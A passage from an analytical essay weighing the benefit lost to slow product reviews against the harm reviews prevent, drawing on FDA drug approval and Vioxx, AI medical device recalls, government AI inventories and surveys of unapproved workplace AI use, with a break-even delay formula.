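The estimate depends heavily on the multiple of 15. At a multiple of five, it falls to $3.4 trillion. An earlier paper by Philipson, Sun and colleagues, *A Re-examination of the Costs of Medical R&D*, estimated what three treatments would have been worth if they had arrived a year sooner. Patients would have gained $19 billion from the HIV drug combinations, and the makers would have earned $4 billion in profit. The corresponding figures were $8 billion and $1 billion for the breast cancer drug Herceptin, and $310 million and $330 million for the lymphoma drug Rituxan. The patients' gain was therefore between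 about one and eight times the profit. Because sales are larger than profits, the gain was an even smaller multiple of sales, well below 15 for all three treatments.

Timing matters almost as much. The products that Americans bought in 2024 are already on the market, so no reform can bring them forward. The $10.1 trillion makes more sense as the eventual gain if every product in a new generation arrives a year early. If companies replace today's products evenly over 20 years, that gain is worth about $7.2 trillion now at the 3.5 percent discount rate used earlier. If each product also has a fixed useful life that starts at approval, so that arriving early mostly moves the benefit forward, the gain falls to about $3.6 trillion. Applying a multiple of five as well reduces it to $1.2 trillion. These estimates leave out market growth and any extra products that faster approval would encourage,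 both of which would raise the total.

The year Philipson wants the FDA to cut would come from the trials of effectiveness, which take up most of the decade and are mainly spent gathering evidence. Coverage such as Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* refers to a year off the "drug review process", but the FDA's median review takes less than ten months. Philipson values the products at 15 times their price because they passed those trials. If companies tested less, more of what they sold would be useless and the multiple would fall. He proposes ways to shorten the trials without losing the evidence, such as comparing patients with outside records instead of a new control group, and his total depends on those methods working about as well as the current trials.

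### What AI tools have saved

Unlike a drug, an AI assistant for office staff has no sales record, so departments usually estimate its benefit by asking users how much time it saves. In the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 civil servants had an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook for the last three months of 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

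The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for the same software over the same months. Its evaluation, also from 2025, used diaries and interviews, and the evaluators also marked set tasks that some staff did with and without the assistant. People with the assistant summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than people without it, although users' diaries had recorded time savings for data analysis.

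The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, but said it had not set out to measure this and had collected little data on it. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of no gain than a measured zero would be. Assistants have also improved a great deal since 2024. The data analysis result is still useful because it shows that people believed they were saving time on work that a marker found slower and worse.

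Medicine offers better measurements. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system scored the scans and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

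That is only an indirect measure of b, because finding a cancer helps a woman only if early treatment improves her outcome. In early 2026 the trial's investigators published a more direct measure, the rate of cancers that came to light between screenings. It was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. By the first measure, a clinic screening 10,000 women a month finds 14 fewer cancers in a month without the system. By the second, about two more cancers surface between screenings, or possibly none. The saved reading time is much more certain, and where radiologists are scarce it may be the larger benefit.

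### Checking a claimed delay cost

Suppose a department says that a six-month review of an office assistant cost it £26 million. It has multiplied 20,000 staff by 26 minutes saved a day, 20 working days a month and an assumed £25 an hour, which comes to about £4.3 million a month.

The estimate should count only the benefit beyond what staff already get from existing tools. If an older assistant gives them a third of the saving, only two-thirds is lost. The estimate should also use a realistic number of users, because people who use a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. If 60 percent of licence holders use it regularly, and timed tasks show half the saving that staff report, the three adjustments together reduce the loss to about £870,000 a month, a fifth of the original claim.

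The length of the delay needs the same scrutiny as the monthly figure. If agreeing a contract with the supplier took four of the six months, and the review ran at the same time, the review added only two months. The claimed loss is then about £1.7 million. That figure still assumes, as the inequality does, that the benefits from those two months are never recovered.

These corrections all lower the figure, but a department can also set it too low. Staff time saved is the easiest benefit to count, but software that helps officials decide benefit claims may help claimants more by getting them their money sooner, and a staff survey would not measure that gain.

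## Estimating the harm a review prevents

The harm a review prevents is harder to estimate than the benefit lost to waiting. When reviewers keep out a harmful product, it injures nobody, so there are no injuries to count. Thalidomide is an exception, because birth defects abroad showed what Kelsey had prevented in the United States.

The number of drugs the FDA refuses is a poor measure of the harm its review prevents. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) reports that companies win approval for 8 percent of the drugs they ask to test in people, but for 90 percent of those they apply to sell. So of every hundred drugs, about nine reach an application and the FDA turns down one. The other 91 drop out earlier, only some of them because they harm people. The FDA prevents part of that harm by requiring trials, but companies would do some of the testing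 anyway because patients can sue over unsafe drugs.

The harm done by products that passed review is easier to see than the harm prevented, and in principle can be used to estimate it. If reviewers catch 60 percent of harmful products, and the ones they miss are typical, they prevent 1.5 times as much harm as they let through. If they catch 90 percent, they prevent nine times as much. But a low injury count might mean that reviewers are strict, that products are safe, or that people reported few injuries.

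### How much harm goes unreported

The FDA collects reports from patients, doctors and drug makers who suspect that a drug has hurt someone, but *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

Merck sold the arthritis drug rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Over 80 million people had taken it. Side-effect reporting works badly for this kind of harm because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

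The World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions received 2,422 reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the first arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after launch. The reports crossed the usual statistical warning threshold a year later, just after the drug had left the market. The two biggest surges came in 2006 and 2008, years after sales had ended. The number of reports probably depended more on publicity than on the number of injuries.

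### The dispute over faster drug reviews

Philipson and colleagues used voluntary reports like these to estimate the harm done by the 1992 user-fee law and its renewal. They estimated that faster reviews gained 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000. In the version they published in 2008, they valued the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, with $7 billion to $11 billion going to drug companies and the rest to patients. Philipson and Sun valued the lost years at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, or about $100,000 to $300,000 for each of the 56,000 years.

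Using the FDA's database of reported drug reactions, Philipson and colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused 8,013 heart attacks needing hospital care and 1,349 deaths. The FDA warns that this database can't be used to determine how often a reaction occurs. Philipson and colleagues meant their estimate of the loss as an upper limit, but in 2024 the political scientist Samuel DeCanio argued that it was far too low.

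DeCanio kept most of their method and replaced the source. Graham and colleagues had compared Californians in the Kaiser Permanente health plan who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers, then scaled the difference up to all American prescriptions. The recalculation runs as follows:

1. Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States.
2. 44 percent were fatal, which gives 38,720 to 61,600 deaths.
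3. Each death cost 16.2 years of life, the figure Philipson and colleagues had used, so the total is 627,264 to 997,920 years.
4. With a year of life at $100,000 and a 9 percent discount rate, the lower total costs $32 billion. At $300,000 and 3 percent, the higher total costs $232 billion.
5. Subtracting these from the $31 billion gain leaves a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion.

DeCanio was generous to the law in two ways. He subtracted from the top of the range of gains, and if he had used the bottom, the smallest loss would have been $18 billion. He also counted only Vioxx, although the FDA withdrew eight other drugs in the same period. The estimates of harm from those drugs came from the same voluntary reports.

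### How many people Vioxx killed

Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, dismissed the estimate by Graham and colleagues, saying "These are not real deaths", because they came from a mathematical model. They did, but so do the gains from faster review. The 44 percent fatality rate is a better reason to question the estimate. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a similar number of American heart attacks, about 100,000, but only about 10,000 deaths. DeCanio describes the 44 percent as the share of heart attacks needing hospital care that were fatal, which looks high for patients who reach a hospital. Graham and colleagues also studied sudden cardiac deaths, many of which happen before the patient reaches a hospital, and this may explain part of the gap.

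The table applies DeCanio's method to each estimate. The third row scales up the 1,349 deaths to account for the 94 percent under-reporting that DeCanio cites for some types of drug.

| Basis of the estimate | US deaths | Years of life lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 1,349 | 22,000 | $1–5 billion |
| One heart attack in ten fatal | 10,000 | 162,000 | $8–38 billion |
| Voluntary reports, scaled up | 22,500 | 364,000 | $19–85 billion |
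| Kaiser study, low | 38,720 | 627,000 | $32–146 billion |
| Kaiser study, high | 61,600 | 998,000 | $51–232 billion |

Measured in years of life, the harm from Vioxx alone would cancel the gain from faster reviews if the drug caused between 11,000 and 19,000 deaths. The estimate of 10,000 deaths is just below that range, and the other estimates based on more than raw reports are above it. Measured in money, 10,000 deaths could leave anything from a gain of about $23 billion to a loss of about $24 billion. The original claim that even the worst case leaves a gain therefore no longer holds. The claim that there was certainly a loss is also weaker than it looks, even assuming the law was to blame for the deaths.

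Vioxx also had some benefits, which neither side's harm figure includes. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The two drugs relieved the arthritis about equally well, but patients on Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries.

### Whether a slower review would have stopped it

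DeCanio admits that the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the user-fee law. His figures show how much harm the drug did, but the faster review caused only part of that harm, possibly none.

Suppose the FDA had taken six months longer to approve the drug, and Merck had still withdrawn it in September 2004. Merck sold it for about 64 months, so the low Kaiser estimate implies about 600 deaths a month. The later launch would have avoided roughly 3,600 deaths, or 59,000 lost years of life, and somewhat more if sales were still growing. That is about a third of the lowest estimate of the law's gain, so the law's benefit still exceeds this harm.

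If a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market entirely, the law did far more harm than good. If that outcome was uncertain, the law's net effect depends on how likely it was. The law did net harm if the chance was above 29 to 49 percent on the low Kaiser estimate, or above 18 to 31 percent on the high one.

The evidence is mixed on whether a longer review would catch a drug's harms. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. But VIGOR's results reached a journal only in November 2000, about eighteen months after approval. Even then they were hard to interpret, because the trial had no placebo group and its investigators could suggest that naproxen protects the heart. A few more months with the same file might have changed nothing. DeCanio says that Merck understood the heart risk before approval, and *Why we need easy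 access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that heart attacks and deaths were missing from accounts of the main trials. If so, the reviewers needed the full data much more than extra time.

### One product can outweigh the rest

Philipson and Sun report that 2.5 percent of the drugs the FDA approved from 1979 to 2002 later left the market. That low rate doesn't necessarily mean the harm was small, because one drug can cause much of it. Even counting only voluntary reports, Vioxx accounts for about two-fifths of the years of life lost to the nine withdrawn drugs.

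Vioxx posed a modest risk to each patient. A later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per thousand patients, so a doctor with fifty patients on the drug would have expected less than one. At that rate, 80 million users would have had about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes every user ran the same risk as the people in the trial, and many must have taken the drug only briefly. But a small risk in a very common product can do great harm before any one doctor notices. According to the same article on trial data, a class of heart-rhythm drugs killed an estimated 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. An early trial of one of those drugs had found nine deaths among patients taking it and one among those on placebo, but nobody published the results.

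In the earlier example of a hundred hospital tools, a review that caught three of the five harmful ones broke even at 2.4 months. If one of those five ran in twenty times as many hospitals, it would do $60 million of damage instead of $3 million. A review that caught it and two others would break even at about 17 months, while a review that missed it and caught three of the others would still break even at 2.4 months. Whether the review catches that one tool matters far more than its average catch rate. A past record that happens not to include such a product will therefore make reviews look much less valuable than they are. Delaying a good tool also costs far more when it is widely used, so an organisation has reason to review its most widely used tools first and most carefully.

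### What testing catches in AI tools

The closest thing to a full record for an AI tool comes from Amsterdam, which spent about five years on a model to select welfare applications for fraud checks. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, journalists followed the project and gave city officials tests to run on the real data. Early testing showed ethnic bias, and the city adjusted the model. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register then listed equal treatment as an advantage of the approach, based on a bias analysis done before the pilot.

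The city then tried the model on real applications, and it was biased again. A summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund mentions bias against women among the remaining problems. The model was also no more effective than the case workers. The city dropped it in autumn 2024.

Tests on past data revealed one fault and led to a change, but the faults that ended the project appeared only in the live pilot. The pilot also showed that b, the monthly benefit, was close to zero, so welfare applicants and staff had lost very little during the long wait. Still, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, and some applicants went through a biased system during the pilot, although an employee checked the applications it flagged.

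Nobody has calculated how much harm the city avoided, but other Dutch systems give a rough idea. An algorithm played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal in which officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over it. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports found a model that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. The childcare case would overstate the harm from a model that only chose which applications staff looked at, but it shows how large a failure a test has to be able to catch.

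There are more cases to study among medical devices. Most AI devices reach American hospitals through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't have to run a forward-looking trial in patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives its result in its title. Makers can still run clinical studies, so researchers can compare devices that had them with devices that didn't.

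Lee, Kramer and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

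Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap in 903 devices. Makers recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. If the studies explained all of that difference, they would be catching about two-thirds of the faulty devices. But the type of device also matters a great deal, since the recall rate was 12.1 percent for products that combine software with hardware and 2.1 percent for software alone. After allowing for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's one-year recall risk was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, which implies that studies catch about a quarter of faulty devices. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero.

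Ren and colleagues also report a median of about fifteen months from approval to recall, which gives a first real estimate of L, the time a harmful product stays in use. If we use fifteen months instead of six in the hospital example and keep the invented damage figures, the break-even delay is about 2.5 months at the lower catch rate and 6.6 months at the higher. Recalls are an imperfect sign of harm, because some fix minor faults and some faulty devices are never recalled. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no problem report in either the American or the European database that Ren and colleagues searched.

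### What paperwork catches

Many AI reviews consist of reading what the vendor or the project team has written. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 mostly American public bodies, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Of these, 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset that a buyer could check. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that the form is complete.

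A reviewer with only these forms would have little chance of catching a faulty tool. Some officials respond to a vague answer by asking a better question, and Kuehnert and colleagues think this is the form's real use. The study did not track whether any government rejected a product because of a FactSheet, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it.

US federal agencies have stricter rules, but their records are also thin. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the lists of AI uses that agencies publish each year. In 2025 agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 high-impact tools already in use, 45 percent of the total. The VA accounted for 94 of them. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the owner "relied on DOJ AI governance practices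 to evaluate impacts and risks". Some agencies may have done careful work and not published it.

Some tools drop out of the high-impact category, as the Energy Department's two Copilot products did. Of 272 tools that agencies called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were not classed as high-impact a year later. The Justice Department's Bureau of Prisons and Office of Justice Programs each listed a use of PATTERN, which scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but only the Office of Justice Programs called its use high-impact.

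An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows how hard it is to judge a review from its files. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general looked at five AI uses and found testing documents for one. IRS managers said staff had checked the data for the others. They may have, but without records nobody can tell what the checks found or whether they changed anything. The IRS also promised to finish impact assessments for high-impact tools by November 2026, although the tools were already running. Federal agencies withdrew some tools around the April 2026 deadline, but a withdrawal alone doesn't show that a tool was harmful.

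Written reviews can also find a problem without preventing deployment. At one municipality, a fundamental rights impact assessment of the Avola system noted a lack of proper tools for evaluating or auditing the algorithm. The municipality deployed it anyway, according to the interview questions in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). A catch rate should therefore count only the cases where finding a problem changes what happens.

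### A harm that a long review missed

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania took four years to introduce a tool that scores families when somebody calls its child-welfare hotline. The process included an external ethical review, and the county calls it a model of responsible governance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an independent analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. Hotline staff cut that gap to 9 percent by looking at the whole case and allowing for the tool's limits.

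A safeguard that operated after approval, staff's freedom to overrule the score, closed more than half of the gap. This lowers the harm a pre-use review can be credited with preventing, since staff would have caught part of it anyway. It also makes any later change that leaves staff with less time or freedom to overrule the score more harmful.

Cases like this come to light because researchers look for them. The public record of AI harm is small. *The AI Incident Database*, a curated collection of public reports, held 1,400 incidents in May 2026, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) set aside 187 of them because AI was incidental to the harm. The WHO received more reports than that of heart attacks among patients taking a single drug, Vioxx, though the comparison is loose because one AI incident can involve many people.

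Mistakes that outsiders can check are also more likely to be recorded. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Western Australia is seeking a refund from the consultancy Deloitte for a report on universities that contained invented references and wrong sums. Anyone can look up a reference, but a family that the county investigated because of a slightly inflated score has no way of knowing that the score was wrong.

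An organisation can still measure its own catch rate without waiting for injuries. It can put a few tools with known faults into the queue, without telling reviewers which ones, and count how many they stop or fix. Ten tools would be a small sample, so if reviewers caught six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The break-even delay in the original hospital example would then be between one and three and a half months, so a six-month review would be too long at either end of the range.

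## Use that goes on without approval

The break-even formula assumes that nobody uses a tool until its review ends. For many AI tools that is wrong, because anyone with a web browser can open a public chatbot on a personal account. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a definition of shadow AI as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". An analyst who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot that her employer has never assessed is a shadow user, and so is a doctor who drafts a patient's letter with one. Specialised tools are harder to use this way. Nobody can connect colonoscopy software to a hospital's equipment from a personal account, so that software does stay out of use until its review ends.

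Shadow use makes some of the benefit and harm of approved use happen earlier. It may also do damage that approved use would not, because it happens outside the employer's controls.

### What the surveys count

Estimates of the share of workers who use AI without approval range from 17 to 59 percent. BlackFog (2026), Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* and LexisNexis' *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed workers in several industries. So did the news site Cybernews, whose results appear in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed American health workers.

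| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | Over 1,000 US employees | AI tools the company has not formally approved | 59% |
| LexisNexis | 1,400 professionals worldwide | Generative AI without formal approval | 53% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US staff at firms with over 500 employees | AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
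| Lenovo | 6,000 staff in 12 countries at firms with 1,000 or more | AI use beyond the IT department's oversight | Up to 33% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Over 500 US health workers | "Unauthorized" AI tools | 17% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. A tool can lack formal approval because the employer forbade it, is still deciding, or has no approval process at all. In the Cybernews sample, only 10 percent said their company strictly prohibited unapproved tools, while 23 percent said it had no official policy, 16 percent did not know whether it had one, and 16 percent said it actively encouraged such use. More than half of the shadow users said their managers knew and supported them. PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails* found something similar among American workers who use AI, where 68 percent said their employer encouraged it and under 7 percent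 said their employer discouraged it. So employers have neither formally approved nor forbidden much of the use these surveys count.

"Unauthorized" sounds more like breaking a rule, which may be one reason the hospital figure is the lowest. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* gets a larger figure from the same survey by adding the 40 percent who had only come across such tools to the 17 percent who had used them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* describes a Black Book Market Research survey in which 58 percent of front-line staff had used a general tool such as ChatGPT for work in the past month. Only 136 front-line staff answered, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, and the 58 percent may include staff who had permission.

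Companies with something to sell published most of these figures. BlackFog sells software that stops data leaving a company, and Wolters Kluwer sells clinical decision software. Lenovo's release ends by advertising a managed security service. In the headline, Lenovo says that 70 percent of enterprise AI is uncontrolled, but 70 percent is the share of employees who use AI every week. According to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, Lenovo's actual estimate was between a fifth and a third. Pressat's *The AI approval paradox*, a release about the Cybernews survey, quotes an executive of nexos.ai, which sells AI platforms to companies. The sponsors chose the questions and the headlines, though this doesn't make the answers false.

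*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the best academic source. It reports a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of them employees. University researchers ran the survey, with some funding from the consultancy KPMG. Among employees who use AI at work, 70 percent use free public tools and 42 percent use tools from their employer. Some 44 percent had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, or 31 percent if those who answered "rarely" are excluded.

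Gillespie and colleagues also found that staff in public administration, health care and transport reported the lowest use of AI at work, between 43 and 47 percent, compared with 72 to 85 percent in IT, finance and the media. After accounting for how often people used AI, they found no difference between industries in careless or improper use. Public servants and nurses therefore seem to break the rules less mainly because they use AI less, and unapproved use in those sectors may grow as they use it more. The samples within each industry were not representative, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

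All these surveys depend on people reporting their own AI use. In the Gillespie study, 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used AI, and some of them may have hidden it from researchers too.

### From a share of staff to a share of use

The break-even calculation uses s, the share of a tool's normal use that goes on while the employer is still deciding. None of these percentages measures s, because the surveys count an employee who tried an unapproved chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day.

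A better source for s is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records. About 43 percent of the workers had employers who encouraged AI chatbots, and 6 percent had employers who prohibited them. With encouragement, 83 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work, and those users did so on about 37 percent of working days. Without encouragement, 47 percent had used one, on about 23 percent of working days. Multiplying the share of workers by the share of days gives use on 31 percent of all working days with encouragement and 11 percent without, so roughly a third of the use happens without the employer's support.

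Use is lower still under outright bans. Humlum and Vestergaard found that adoption is about a third of the baseline rate where employers ban chatbots. If that baseline is the 47 percent, and workers who defy a ban use chatbots as often as other unsupported workers, about 12 percent of normal use continues. An employer might therefore expect an s of about 35 percent if it says nothing while it reviews a chatbot, and about 12 percent if it forbids use during the review.

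These figures compare different workplaces, not the same workplace before and after a rule changed. Employers in finance and law are more likely to ban chatbots, and although the figures compare similar workers in the same occupation, those under a ban may have less use for a chatbot anyway. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2024, so workers are probably more tempted to ignore a ban now. Still, rules clearly have some effect. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), based on an earlier round of the Danish research, reports that employer restrictions often held workers back.

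A ban also reduces use unevenly. Under a ban, about 80 percent of the usual gap between men's and women's use remained even though total use was far lower, which implies that men were roughly twice as likely as women to be using a forbidden chatbot. During a long review, then, people who follow the rules lose a benefit that some of their colleagues keep.

### Whether slow approval is the cause

Yaw Fellin, an executive at Wolters Kluwer, argues that health workers may take risks when they have no approved options. BlackFog's respondents seem to agree, since 63 percent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved tool. That is an opinion about a hypothetical case, and some of them will never act on it. According to HRD, 22 percent of AI users in the Lenovo survey said their employer provided no AI tools. That share is close to Lenovo's lower estimate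 of use outside IT oversight, but the two groups may not be the same people.

Other answers in the same surveys suggest causes other than delay. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent of workers had approved tools, yet 59 percent used unapproved ones. Even if every worker without an approved tool had used an unapproved one, they would make up only 48 percent of the sample. The remaining 11 percent must have had approved tools, so at least a fifth of workers with approved tools also used unapproved ones. Only a third of the people who used the approved tools said these fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 34 percent of workers used free versions of tools their company had approved. Those tools had already passed review, and the obstacle may have been a shortage of paid licences.

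Slow approval queues also don't easily explain why senior staff use unapproved tools. In the Cybernews survey, 93 percent of executives and senior managers used them, even though they can presumably get a tool approved more easily than a clerk can.

Opponents of bans like to cite a finding by Gillespie and colleagues that 67 percent of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI had uploaded company information to a public tool. The figure was 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective. But some employers ban AI because staff have already been careless with it, as Samsung did in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot. A ban also drives away casual users and leaves the determined ones. Suppose 100 people would use AI at a workplace with no policy, and 33 of them would upload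 company information. If a ban cut the number of users to a third, as in Denmark, and 67 percent of those remaining uploaded something, the number of uploaders would fall to 22 even though the share of users who upload had doubled.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy, and it let the service return on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the authority gave no warning and was not reacting to ChatGPT's economic effects, so later changes in behaviour are easier to attribute to the block.

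In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked for signs that people were getting around Italy's block on ChatGPT. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than the level estimated without the block. The rise faded over the next three days, as expected if people had found what they wanted. That week, about 9 percent more people used the harder-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, while the number using the ordinary entry points hardly changed.

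The same paper reported that Italian programmers with an organisational affiliation became about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers and used broader measures of output, found no significant overall effect. Less experienced programmers did slightly more during the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The monthly benefit, b, of an early chatbot to these programmers may therefore have been close to zero, although current models are far better at writing code.

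Kreitmeir and Raschky now call the evidence of circumvention tentative. It counts searches and connections, not people who resumed working with ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs on their own systems, and programmers could still legally use GitHub Copilot and other chatbots. The Italian case shows that some people quickly look for a way around a sudden block, but not how many would keep using one through a six-month review.

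The most direct test of the delay theory would be to count unapproved use in one organisation before and after it supplied an approved tool. The closest evidence comes from Denmark, where many employers restricted ChatGPT at first and most schemes to encourage chatbots began between the surveys of late 2023 and late 2024. Over that year the share of workers who had used ChatGPT for work rose from 40 to 49 percent. Chatbot use was growing everywhere at the time, so the schemes can't explain all of the rise. But supplying a tool seems to create new users as well as reveal existing ones. A quicker review should therefore reduce unapproved use where staff have no approved tool, and do much less where the approved tool is worse than the free one.

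### What the harm amounts to

Most of the measured harm is data exposure. About 48 percent of AI users in the Gillespie study had uploaded company information such as financial, sales or customer data to public tools. BlackFog reports that 33 percent of employees had shared research or data sets with unapproved tools, 27 percent data about colleagues such as names, pay or performance, and 23 percent financial statements or sales figures. These uploads create a risk of loss, but the data may never reach anyone who could misuse it.

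The loss figure that people quote comes from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the study found that one organisation in five had a breach due to shadow AI, and that organisations with high levels of it paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Journal of Accountancy describes the $670,000 as the extra cost of a breach "caused by shadow AI", but IBM's comparison shows only a correlation. An organisation that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use probably doesn't know much about its other software either, and poor security in general would make breaches more expensive with or without AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of the risk to critical infrastructure, likewise reports that unapproved applications often stay in use for long periods and are increasingly linked to data exposure, but that link is also a correlation.

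The break-even calculation needs x, the extra monthly loss from using a tool without approval rather than with it. Some of the harm people blame on shadow AI therefore doesn't count. In the Gillespie study, 56 percent of AI users had made mistakes at work because of AI, but people make mistakes with approved tools too. x should include only the losses caused by missing safeguards, such as a contract that stops the supplier from keeping the data.

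Breach costs also leave out harm to patients. One in ten respondents in a Wolters Kluwer survey said they had used an unauthorized tool for direct patient care. If one of those tools gave bad advice, the harm would fall on the patient, and staff who hide their use of AI would be unlikely to report the cause.

### The break-even delay with shadow use

Shadow use changes three parts of the sum. A good tool under review now costs only (1 − s)·b a month in lost benefit, because staff already get the rest. Unapproved use costs s·x a month whether the tool is good or harmful. If the tool is harmful, the people already using it cause s·h a month, which the review comes too late to prevent. Averaging over good and harmful tools gives

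T* = (q·d·h·L − c) / [(1 − s)(1 − q)·b + s·x + s·q·h]

This holds for reviews shorter than L, the time it takes someone to notice that a tool in use is harmful. In a longer review, someone might notice harm from the unapproved use before the reviewers finish. The formula also assumes that staff use the tool under review, but many will use a free substitute with a different risk of harm.

In the invented hospital example, the review prevents $90,000 of harm per tool, and each month of waiting costs $38,000. If 40 percent of use goes on without approval, the lost benefit falls to $22,800 a month, but the harmful tools already in use add $10,000 a month. If x is zero, the break-even delay rises from 2.4 months to 2.7. If x is $30,000, unapproved use adds $12,000 more a month, and the break-even delay falls to 2.0 months.

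The value of s does not affect whether shadow use lengthens or shortens the tolerable delay. An average month of full use of an unreviewed tool is worth (1 − q)·b in benefit minus q·h in harm, or $38,000 − $25,000 = $13,000. If x is less than $13,000, shadow use does more good than harm on average and lowers the cost of waiting, but if x is larger, shadow use raises that cost.

| Share of use that goes on (s) | x = 0 | x = $13,000 | x = $30,000 | x = $100,000 |
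|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 months | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 12% | 2.5 months | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 2.7 months | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 3.3 months | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The 12 percent row roughly matches the Danish estimate under a ban, and the 40 percent row is a little above the Danish figure for workers without encouragement. Within that range, shadow use matters less than the tenfold uncertainty about h or q, unless x is very large.

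IBM's figure gives a rough idea of how large x could be. If the hospital system has one breach a year and unapproved tools cause the whole $670,000 difference, they cost it about $56,000 a month, or $5,600 for each of ten tools. Since that is the loss at 40 percent of full use, x is about $14,000, almost exactly the threshold. With a breach every five years instead, x is about $2,800, and shadow use makes waiting slightly cheaper. The estimate generously treats a correlation as a cause, but it leaves out losses to the people whose records leaked, which the hospital never pays for.

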